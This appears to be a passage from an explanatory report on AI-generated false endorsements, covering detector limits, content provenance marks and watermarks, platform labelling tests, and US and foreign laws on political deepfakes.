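Requiring a higher score before flagging a clip also reduces false alarms, but it lets more fakes through. Lin and colleagues point out that ordinary users can't set this threshold sensibly, because they have no set of clips known to be real or fake. The right balance depends on the use. A platform that removes flagged clips automatically needs far fewer false alarms than a journalist who treats a flag as a reason to make some calls.

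### Why text is different

Software now detects AI writing far more reliably than AI video. In *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026), the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the 9,687 English documents written by humans, and Gemini wrongly flagged one. The texts averaged about 750 words, so results for short letters might be worse.

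This is of little use against forged letters, because who wrote the words and who approved them are separate questions. A letter in Keller's name could have any of four histories:

| | Keller approved it | Keller did not approve it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrote it** | She asked a chatbot for help | A forger used a chatbot |
| **A person wrote it** | She wrote it herself or signed a form letter | A forger typed it or copied someone else's letter |

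A detector can tell the rows apart, but the council needs to know the column.

Many people use AI to help write sincere letters. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates that AI helped write roughly 18% of the text in Americans' complaints about financial companies by late 2024, and someone complaining about their own bank almost certainly means it.

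Detectors can also flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) describes a test of Pangram and its competitor GPTZero on abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them. Neither detector flagged any of the originals, but after an AI model lightly polished the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. When the researchers put AI rewrites through a further step meant to make them seem human, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. An official who discarded flagged letters could therefore reject one from a resident who had a chatbot fix her grammar, while accepting forged letters that had been altered to hide the use of AI.

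Some tools also label text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT came out. The tools rarely labelled these essays "AI", but false alarms rose sharply when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels.

Desai and colleagues also asked models who had supplied a text's ideas, as distinct from its prose. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered correctly about 97% of the time. Knowing where the ideas came from still doesn't establish whether Keller agreed. People who sincerely sign form letters adopt someone else's ideas, and a forger can put Keller's name on a human campaigner's idea.

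Recognising a particular writer's style looks more promising. Given only the text, Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews. A confident attribution of a senator's supposed letter to a lobbyist would be worth investigating. But the senator may have approved a letter that someone else drafted, so a different style would not prove forgery. The method also depends on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, could not identify who wrote any of 91 stories by writers it didn't know, and most people who write to an air board have published very little.

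### What investigators do instead

Before Chandra and colleagues could test any detector, they had to determine which of their clips were fake, mostly by other means. They searched for the original using reverse image searches and quotations, compared clips with full-length recordings, read fact-checkers' reports, and looked for mismatched lips and other visible mistakes. If they still couldn't tell, they marked the clip "unknown" and left it out. When the team's leader rechecked a sample, the two labels differed for 7% to 9% of items, mostly over whether there was enough evidence. They disagreed about real versus fake in no more than about 2% of cases.

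Finding the source footage works especially well against fakes that alter a genuine video. For example, anyone who found the original Isabelle Bourdon video could hear that she never mentioned Germany's election. A fully generated video has no original, but failing to find one is weak evidence of a fake, since a genuine recording may never have appeared online before.

Asking the person also deals with a case that detectors can't. Chandra and colleagues could not always distinguish a cloned voice from a skilled human impressionist, and they mention the comedian Jordan Peele's imitation of Barack Obama as an example. A detector has to tell the two apart, but the person imitated can say they never gave the endorsement, whichever way it was made.

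Asking the person named doesn't always get an honest answer, or any answer. The dead can't reply, and only five of the 172 people the South Coast air district wrote to replied. Someone embarrassed by a genuine recording has a reason to call it fake, so investigators have to check a denial against the person's diary, witnesses or other recordings of the event.

Tracing the account, phone number or internet address behind a message can show who sent it, but it usually requires records that only a platform, phone company or agency holds. Tracing can't establish consent by itself, so it works best combined with asking the people named whether they authorised the message. In New Mexico, analysing the wording of the Project Jupiter comments could not have revealed that 22 of them came from one computer, and investigators still needed the officials named on those comments to say they had not authorised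 them.

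## Can marking and signing content show where it came from?

Companies that make AI tools can mark what their tools produce by attaching a signed record to each file or hiding a pattern in the picture or sound. If the file is undamaged, a program designed to find these marks can recognise the tool's output much more reliably than detection software, whose results are guesses based on traces that generators leave by accident. But this only works if the forger uses a tool that adds the marks, and if they last until someone checks.

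### Content Credentials

Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing Content Credentials in 2021. The standard behind them is called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which oversees it. Suppose a campaign generates a picture of Ruth Keller holding a placard that reads "Fund the bus line", using a tool that follows the standard:

1. The tool writes a record containing its own name, the time and a note that AI made the picture.
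2. It calculates a *hash*, a number that serves as a fingerprint of the file, and adds it to the record. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.
3. The company behind the tool signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret one.
4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks that the signature belongs to a trusted signer.

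A sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance* shows the viewer a trusted signature from OpenAI, the name of the image model, and the creation time, 18:34 on 27 July 2026. The record doesn't identify the user or contain the prompt, so the council couldn't identify the campaign from it.

Content Credentials reveal tampering only if the record is left in place, although journalists often call them tamperproof. If the campaign changes the placard in the picture, the hash no longer matches, and if it edits the record, the signature is no longer valid. But the campaign can also delete the whole record, which leaves a picture like the billions that never had one.

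Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard to sign genuine recordings. Signing could weaken the liar's dividend, because a politician would find it harder to dismiss a gaffe as AI-generated if the camera had signed the file. A signature isn't conclusive, though, since a forger can use a signing camera to film a screen playing a deepfake.

### Invisible watermarks

SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, is part of the picture or sound itself. A simplified watermark shows how this can work. In a picture with a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255, software uses a secret key to pick half the pixels at random. It makes those one step brighter and the rest one step darker, a change nobody can see. Someone with the key then compares the average brightness of the two groups. The averages would typically differ by about 0.1 in an unmarked picture with ordinary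 contrast, but they differ by about 2 in the marked one. If someone crops the picture to 1% of its area, chance alone produces differences of about 1, so a difference of 2 is no longer convincing evidence of a watermark.

SynthID watermarks images with two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One adds the signal, and the other learns to find it even in damaged copies. According to OpenAI, which now also uses SynthID, the watermark can survive screenshots, light edits and some cropping, but heavy cropping or compression can make it undetectable. For audio, OpenAI's checking tool works best on clips of 10 to 60 seconds. A robocall like the Biden one would be long enough, but telephone networks compress speech, which might weaken the signal.

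Signed records and watermarks complement each other. A signed record can contain a file's detailed history but can be removed by a screenshot or a change of format, while a watermark holds little information but is harder to remove. OpenAI began attaching signed Content Credentials to images in 2024 and added SynthID watermarks in May 2026 for this reason, as it explains in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It extended SynthID to audio in July.

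OpenAI also watermarks text, but by default only for ChatGPT users in the European Union, where the AI Act requires marking. Its system uses a secret key to slightly shift which likely words the model chooses, and a detector with the same key checks whether a text follows that pattern more often than chance. When OpenAI set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it caught 69% of watermarked texts in Spanish and 42% in Romanian. OpenAI then strengthened the watermark for languages where detection was weaker.

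This would not help an air board much with forged letters. Short texts are hard to check, and only research, academic and similar institutions can apply to use the detector. Like other ways of detecting AI writing, the detector can't show whether the person named approved the letter.

### From the generator to the feed

Suppose the campaign wants to run its picture of Keller as an advertisement on social media. It can avoid both signals from the start by using a model that runs on its own computer and adds neither. Even commercial tools have not always added both signals. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that the software developers' version of OpenAI's video generator Sora did not attach Content Credentials. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora.

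Even if the tool adds both signals, the campaign might lose the credentials just by saving the file. A journalist at The Decoder found that Sora's download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking the same video and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without them.

Next, the campaign adds a slogan and exports the advertisement in another format. This can remove the credentials, but the watermark will probably survive. It is less likely to survive if the campaign cuts out Keller's face and pastes it into a genuine photo of a rally, because the marked pixels then make up only a small part of the picture.

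When the campaign uploads the advertisement, the platform may discard any remaining credentials and weaken the watermark by compressing the image. The platform's software also has to look for the right kind of mark. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says that Meta's AI tool recorded the use of AI in a part of the file that Instagram read but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest recognised OpenAI's Content Credentials but not Google's, although both companies follow the same standard.

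Finally, the platform has to show what it found somewhere people will look. Even then, voters may share the picture as a screenshot without the label.

### What the marks can't show

Even if both signals reached the council intact, they would show only that an AI tool had processed the picture. Keller might have asked for the picture herself, or approved it after the campaign sent it to her. OpenAI warns that a signal doesn't reveal how much of a file its tools changed, so a real photo that Keller had brightened with ChatGPT could carry the same watermark as an entirely invented one. Someone embarrassed by a real photo could also run it through an AI tool and point to the resulting mark as evidence that the photo was fake.

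A missing mark is even less informative. The picture may come from a camera, an older product, another company's generator or a model that never adds marks, or it may have lost its mark before it was checked. OpenAI's checking tool therefore reports no conclusion when it finds no mark.

Visible labels can make this worse by giving unlabelled pictures credibility they haven't earned. *SB 1000* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) attributes this point to the AI labelling bill's author. If a platform labels most of the AI pictures in someone's feed, the fake of Keller will look more trustworthy without a label.

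A signature could be evidence of consent if it came from the person to whom the endorsement is attributed. If Keller signed the finished advertisement with a key known to be hers, the council would have good reason to believe she approved it. But the signatures on AI-generated files come from the companies that make the tools. A missing personal signature would also be little evidence against consent until most people sign their endorsements. Candidates could start signing sooner than private citizens because they publish many videos and have staff to manage the keys.

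### Do platforms keep and show the marks?

In October 2025 the Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in the description, which viewers had to click to see.

That month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a much larger test of how often platforms label AI content. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of images. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others.

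In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About half |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

These tests probably overstate how often platforms would label a forger's work. The testers used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and nobody tried to remove the marks. A forger would have a reason to remove them and could choose tools that add none.

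Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to fix the problem and need only the will. The failures support his view, because they depended on which tool made a file, which device uploaded it and which platform received it. Fixing such mismatches is far easier than recognising unmarked fakes.

Asking a chatbot is a poor way to check whether a picture is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, and most couldn't recognise AI-generated content even when they had made it themselves. A chatbot that can't read the relevant watermark has to judge a picture by its appearance. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini can read SynthID, a hidden watermark.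 In five tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, Gemini recognised images from Google's own generator every time, even after the testers had removed the visible watermark. Five tests are very few, but reading SynthID could explain why Gemini did better than most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests.

### California's AI Transparency Act

Since 2 August 2026, California has required makers of widely used AI generators to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool that checks for it. That month, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies with enough users for the law to apply. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public tool. Of the other six, only one had a tool that recognised every image its own generator had made.

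On 30 September the state rewrote the law through SB 1000, with immediate effect. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), extends the law to every generator publicly accessible in California, however few users it has. The hidden disclosure must name the company and the system, give the time, and indicate whether the system created the content or altered it. That last detail would help Keller if she had asked an AI tool to edit a real photo. Minor changes such as brightening or cropping don't require a disclosure. The disclosure must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible.

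According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 also ended companies' duty to offer users a visible label. The law therefore depends heavily on the platforms, since people can't see a hidden disclosure unless a platform or a checking tool shows it to them.

The platforms' duties begin on 1 January 2027, under an earlier amendment in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). Platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to look for standard provenance data, show people clearly what they find and, where technically feasible, avoid knowingly removing it. That would prohibit much of what the Post observed. Sites that host AI models for download will also be barred from knowingly offering models that don't add the disclosures, though a forger who already has such a model can keep using it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will have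 to build in, as far as feasible, signed or similar records of when a recording was made and on what device.

AB 853 set the penalty at $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation. If a court counted only the days, a platform that broke the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, about what Meta earned every six minutes in 2024. A court that counted every stripped file separately could impose a much larger penalty. Only the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel can bring these cases, so someone like Keller couldn't sue under the law. The law also doesn't require marks in text, so it doesn't cover forged letters.

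### Searching for a registered face

YouTube also uses the opposite approach, *likeness detection*, which doesn't depend on the forger's tools. A person registers their face, and YouTube looks for it in other people's videos. YouTube developed the system with the Hollywood talent agency CAA.

To enrol, a person must be an adult who owns or manages a YouTube channel. They submit a government ID and a short selfie video, and YouTube can take up to five days to verify them. YouTube then makes a template of the person's face from the selfie video and their own uploads, much as Meta does with celebrities' photos, and compares each newly uploaded video with the template once. The person sees a list of possible matches and decides whether to ask for removal. The list can include genuine footage, which YouTube won't remove as a privacy violation.

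The main advantage of this method is that it shows a video to the person depicted in it, who knows whether they agreed to it. A watermark would look the same on an approved clone and a forged one, but the person depicted can report only the forged one.

YouTube opened the system to members of its programme for paid creators in October 2025. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists, but wouldn't tell reporters who was in it, even when they asked about Donald Trump. By May, any adult creator could enrol, although the feature remained experimental and was unavailable in some countries.

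The identity check stops people from posing as someone else to get videos removed. It also requires people to give YouTube biometric data, which it can keep for up to three years after they last sign in. The dead can't record a selfie video, so the system as YouTube describes it offers no obvious way to protect someone like Martin Luther King Jr. Private citizens without a channel would have to create one before someone uploaded a fake video of them, because YouTube doesn't scan older videos.

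A likeness match does not guarantee removal. YouTube promises in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* to consider parody and satire, even when they criticise world leaders. This exception matters because politicians often want to remove satire as well as fakes.

Since August 2026, a person can also make a claim that blocks a video completely, as Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, describes. The uploader can dispute it on four grounds:

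- the person explicitly consented;
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest;
- nobody altered it or made it with AI;
- the claimed content isn't in the video.

Labelling the video as AI-generated is not a defence. This rule is better for false endorsements than a simple duty to disclose, because it makes consent part of the decision. However, if a block stayed in place while YouTube considered a dispute, a candidate could keep a legitimate parody offline for the last days before a vote.

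Voices are less well protected. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes voice as an extra layer that should make matches more accurate, while Stout, in *Made on YouTube 2026*, reports that voice detection will come later. On 4 December 2026 YouTube began introducing a tool that finds imitations of participating artists' singing voices, according to Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. Neither singing detection nor face matching would catch an advertisement that shows a product while a clone of a senator's speaking voice endorses it.

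The only results YouTube has given are in Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). The company said creators flagged relatively few videos for removal in the first year. Amjad Hanif, a YouTube vice president, said most matches were "fairly benign or additive to their overall business." That may be true for entertainers, who can benefit when fans share AI clips of them, but politicians and doctors are likely to get more hostile fakes. YouTube gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how many fakes the system missed or how many removal requests YouTube refused.

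The search also covers only YouTube. It would not have found the TikTok videos of David Taylor-Robinson, the Liverpool professor whose likeness was used to advertise a menopause supplement, even if he had enrolled.

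## What do election laws and platform ad rules require?

YouTube's likeness detection leaves the decision about an AI clone to the person it depicts, but American election law rarely does. Congress has passed no statute aimed at AI in campaigns. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, Shapanka describes campaigns working with outdated rules meant for other problems and sees no consensus among the states.

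### Federal rules

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, soon after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as artificial. A campaign therefore generally needs the recipient's consent before it plays a voice clone to a mobile phone, and someone who gets an unlawful call can sue for at least $500. The ruling does not require consent from the person whose voice is cloned, so it would not stop a campaign from playing an unauthorized clone of a politician to voters who had signed up for its automated calls.

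The Federal Election Commission enforces an old ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. Federal candidates and people working for them may not falsely claim to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages that candidate or party. In September 2024 the commission declined to write a new rule on AI and instead issued an interpretation confirming that the ban applies regardless of the technology used. A campaign that released a concession speech in a clone of its rival's voice would probably violate the ban.

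Most false endorsements fall outside this ban. Taylor Swift is neither a candidate nor a party, so the ban doesn't cover a fake endorsement from her. It covers groups with no tie to a candidate only when they raise money fraudulently. It probably doesn't cover the Schumer video either, because the Republican committee released the video under its own name and did not pretend to be Schumer's campaign.

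Federal rules don't require broadcasters to disclose AI in political ads. In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring radio and television stations to ask whether a political ad contained AI-generated content and, if it did, to say so on air, but it has not adopted the proposal. The Communications Act also forbids stations to censor a legally qualified candidate's own ads. If a candidate appears in an ad alongside a deepfake of a rival, the station has to run it as delivered, even if the staff know that the rival never said the words. Because stations can't censor these ads, the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that they can't be sued for defamation over them. Stations can turn down ads from party committees and outside groups.

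### State laws and one statute in detail

By January 2026, more than half of the states had laws on political deepfakes, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen cited in The Washington Times (2026). Raw Story reported in October that 30 states had some disclosure requirement. A few states prohibit deceptive fakes near an election, while most allow them with a label.

Minnesota makes it a crime to knowingly distribute deceptive synthetic media within 90 days before an election with intent to influence voters, according to *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* by aiforlawyers. The offence applies only if the person depicted did not consent.

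Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, combined a prohibition with a disclosure rule by banning deceptive media unless they had a disclaimer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the text. A person broke the law only if all of these were true:

1. The person recklessly distributed the material, by any means, or agreed with someone else to distribute it.
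2. This happened between the first working day of February in an even-numbered year and the general election.
3. The material was an "advertisement", which meant almost any communication that identified a candidate or ballot question and took a side.
4. It depicted an individual saying or doing something that the individual had not said or done.
5. A reasonable viewer or listener would believe the depiction.
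6. Someone had made it with AI or other "digital technology".
7. The distributor recklessly disregarded the risk of harming a candidate's reputation or chances, or of changing how people voted.
8. It lacked the required disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. In an audio recording, a voice had to read it at the beginning and the end.

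A first offence was a petty misdemeanour. The person depicted could sue for damages, and so could groups representing voters likely to be deceived.

If Ruth Keller's bus line had been on the ballot, an unlabelled clone of her praising it would have met every element of the act. The act protected any individual, so it was broader than laws that cover only fakes of candidates. A forged letter in her name would probably have escaped, since it doesn't depict her and has no viewer or listener. Consent was not an element, so the campaign would have needed the disclaimer even if Keller had approved the clone, and the disclaimer would have made the clone legal even if she had refused.

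### California's two laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign ad, labelled as parody, in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom condemned the ad, and that September he signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025, for different reasons.

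California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Judge Mendez ruled that the law is overridden by Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. That reasoning would threaten most state laws that order platforms to take down false endorsements, however carefully a state defined them. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit. X, represented by Cahill, and the other challengers filed their answers in March 2026 (Cahill, 2026).

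AB 2839 applied to the people who distributed the material, and it raised the free speech question directly. When a law restricts speech because of its subject, American courts apply *strict scrutiny*. The state must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve it. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that California met the first requirement. Judge Mendez accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and mentioned the fake Biden call as an example.

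California argued that its law covered only material that would falsely appear to be an authentic record, and that it allowed labelled parody. The state also compared the law to long-standing laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment allows. Its expert added that deepfakes spread too fast and are too memorable for corrections to counter them.

Mendez rejected the comparison with defamation and fraud because those laws generally require real harm, but AB 2839 punished material that was "reasonably likely" to cause it. The Supreme Court has also held that the First Amendment protects some deliberate lies. Mendez wrote that AB 2839 allowed almost anyone "to act as a censorship czar" because anyone who received a deceptive video could sue, while normally only an injured person can sue for defamation.

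California told the court that the law didn't cover obvious humour, but it had weakened that argument by arguing earlier that a voter could have taken the Harris video for a real one. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and the required label was so large that it would have filled the screen in many of the videos.

The ruling is persuasive about parody but less so about false endorsements. Mendez thought that existing laws, including defamation, already help people whose reputations suffer. But few people would think worse of a nurse for backing a bus line, so Keller would have no defamation claim. Mendez also accepted evidence that crowdsourced corrections on X and its chatbot, Grok, were workable alternatives. Later evidence, such as Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with warnings and the Brennan Center's tests of chatbots, casts doubt on that conclusion.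 Because strict scrutiny requires the state to prove that the alternatives fail, such results could help the next state that defends such a law.

Mendez also objected that AB 2839 was biased between viewpoints because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. This distinction left a gap for false endorsements, which usually flatter the candidate they support. A fake that helps one candidate also hurts the rival, but Mendez read the law as not covering such material.

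### Hawaii, Montana and Minnesota

Hawaii's law covered both helpful and harmful fakes, and it also lost in court. The challengers were the Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics. O'Brien wanted to share an AI-generated image of Donald Trump endorsing Josh Green, the state's Democratic governor, to persuade people not to vote for Green. The image would have used a false endorsement as an attack, since Trump's approval would put off many of Green's supporters.

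On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. Park agreed with Mendez that the interest in fair elections was compelling and that the state had not tried less restrictive measures first. The state's own expert conceded that teaching people media skills would help them spot political deepfakes, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park replied that a state can't restrict speech to save money. That is legally correct, but in experiments training has done little to help listeners detect cloned voices, so the expert probably overstated its benefit.

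Park also found the law far too broad. The state's lawyer admitted at a hearing that it could apply to a direct message that only one person saw. The offence also depended on disregarding a "risk" of changing votes, so speakers had to guess what officials would consider risky.

Park's argument that the law would favour some viewpoints in practice applies poorly to false endorsements. Park reasoned that no candidate would sue over a fake that helped their own campaign, but the rival would have good reason to sue, and so might the person falsely shown as a supporter. The act allowed both to ask for an injunction.

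Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomes the decision as a victory for "satiric commentary". That phrase describes the Babylon Bee's work well, but it applies less clearly to O'Brien's Trump image, which would be most effective with voters who believed it was real.

Montana's experience suggests that disclosure laws are also vulnerable. The state requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* describes how a political committee sent out flyers with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. The committee made these false attributions entirely with pictures. Three of the candidates complained to the state's campaign regulator, and the committee and its treasurer,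 Dan Bartel, sued.

On 16 September 2026 a federal judge found that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint and would probably fail strict scrutiny. The judge blocked enforcement only against the committee and Bartel, so everyone else in Montana still had to comply before the midterms. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, suggested that voters could see more AI in campaign ads as a result. Other groups that didn't comply would have been taking a risk, though they could expect the same judge to be sympathetic.

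Minnesota's ban remains in force, and the main challenges to it have stalled without a ruling on whether it is constitutional. Kohls sued there too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative. The trial judge, Laura Provinzino, found that Kohls couldn't challenge the law because clearly labelled parodies weren't deepfakes under its definition. On 9 February 2026, the Eighth Circuit upheld her refusal to block the law. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Franson had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, which undercut the claim of urgency.

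In the same case, an expert on misinformation who supported the state submitted a declaration that cited academic articles that did not exist. The expert had used GPT-4o to help draft it, and Provinzino refused to consider it. The false attributions were unintentional, but they could still have misled the court.

X brought a separate challenge to the Minnesota law. In December 2025, Judge Provinzino denied its request for an early ruling (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). FindLaw explains that X had shown no injury and was unlikely to spread deepfakes recklessly itself. X then amended its complaint. In September 2026, the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

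### What kind of law could survive?

Mendez suggested several narrower laws. A state could prohibit false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or falsehoods that actually interfere with voting or intimidate voters. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates who have suffered real harm. The first would cover the fake Biden call. None would cover a fake Swift endorsement unless it harmed a rival, and it is nearly impossible to prove that one endorsement lost a candidate votes.

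A law based on identity might do better. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported California, compared AB 2839 with laws against impersonating officials and misusing someone's likeness, but admitted that AB 2839 went further. A state could stay closer to those laws by covering only realistic fakes of real people, made without their consent by someone who knew the content was false. It could exempt parody without requiring a label, and give the person copied the right to sue. If the law applied to speech on any subject, a court would have less reason to see it as a restriction on political speech. Minnesota's law already considers consent, but it covers only elections and carries criminal penalties.

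Disclosure rules are more likely to survive a court challenge if the required label is modest. In 2024 Judge Mendez temporarily left in place AB 2839's requirement of a spoken disclosure in audio-only fakes, but he found the whole law invalid the next year. A short notice in a paid ad interferes with the speaker's message far less than a caption that fills the screen, though it also gives less protection to the person being imitated.

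The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI bill would make it illegal nationwide to knowingly distribute deceptive AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate in order to influence an election or raise money. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it with colleagues from both parties in 2023 and again in 2025. The candidate could seek an injunction or damages, but would have to prove the case by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

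The bill avoids some of the problems that got AB 2839 struck down. It exempts parody and satire, it isn't limited to fakes that hurt a candidate, and it doesn't let every recipient sue. It would still restrict speech based on its subject, so a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. It also protects only candidates, so it would cover a fake of Talarico but not one of Swift, King or Keller.

### Other countries

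Governments without a First Amendment have gone further. The table shows the main rules in each place.

| | What the rules cover | When they apply | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI companies must mark synthetic output, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them | All year | Publishers label; platforms must deal with reports of illegal content |
| South Korea | A ban on realistic AI-made campaign material, even if it has a label | The 90 days before a vote; labels are compulsory earlier | Websites, when election officials ask for removal |
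| India | A ban on misleading imitations of people who did not consent, plus labels on AI material | During campaigns | Parties must remove their own material within three hours of learning about it |
| Brazil | A ban on deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even with the person's permission | During campaigns | Platforms can be liable if they don't remove unlawful fakes immediately |

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act imposes both duties, the first on companies whose systems generate content and the second on anyone who uses AI professionally, including campaigns. Openly satirical work needs only a notice that doesn't interfere with the work, a less strict requirement than Hawaii's full-size caption. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide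 turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 50 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks, but it did not propose the same delay for people who publish deepfakes. Some companies acted sooner. In *deepfakes*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick, Beadon and colleagues discuss the text watermark that Anthropic announced in August. They object that the EU designed the act for a threat that never really materialised, and that the burden will fall on people who use AI properly. The first claim is too strong after an election cycle in which American campaigns spent heavily on AI-made ads. The claim about burden is more convincing for text, because a watermark does little to stop forged letters.

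The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. It requires political ads to be labeled as such and to show who sponsored them, and it restricts the use of personal data for targeting. The sponsor requirement makes it harder to hide who paid for a deepfake ad, but the regulation doesn't ban deepfakes. Meta and Google responded by refusing all political ads in the EU, though people can still post fake endorsements on their platforms for free.

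South Korea and Brazil restrict the use of AI clones regardless of who approved them. Brazil's rule, which its top electoral court adopted in 2024, expressly covers living, dead and fictional people. It would forbid a video like the Suharto one even if an heir had given permission. Judges can enforce such a rule easily because they don't have to investigate whether anyone consented. But it also prohibits honest uses. Jennifer Wexton, an American congresswoman whose illness had damaged her speech, addressed the House in 2024 with an AI version of her own voice. A candidate with the same condition could not campaign with such a voice in Brazil.

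India's wording comes closest to addressing what is wrong with a false endorsement, because it depends on whether the person consented and whether voters were likely to be misled. It also suits a country where politicians routinely send out approved AI clones of themselves. The three-hour removal deadline is much shorter than any in American law. But few people can establish in three hours whether a recording is real, so a party may remove a genuine clip when an opponent complains.

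### The platforms' rules for political ads

Since January 2024, Meta has required advertisers to tick a box if a political ad contains realistic AI-made or digitally altered material that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't, a realistic person who doesn't exist, or an invented event. Meta then adds a notice to the ad and records the disclosure in its public ad library. It can reject an ad that lacks the required disclosure and penalise advertisers who repeatedly leave it out.

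Google introduced a similar disclosure rule for election ads in November 2023. It covers synthetic material that inauthentically depicts real or realistic-looking people or events, but exempts minor edits such as cropping. Since 2024, advertisers have also had to tick a box to declare such material. Google generates the notice for some ad formats, and advertisers must add it themselves for the rest.

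X relies more on a general policy against deceptive synthetic media that may cause harm, which covers both ads and ordinary posts. Its owner, Elon Musk, gave users reason not to take the policy seriously in July 2024, when he reposted the Kohls video of Harris to well over 100 million followers without saying it was a parody.

None of these rules requires the consent of the person shown. A campaign that makes the required disclosure can run an AI clone of an opponent, or of a singer who has endorsed nobody, without violating the disclosure rule.

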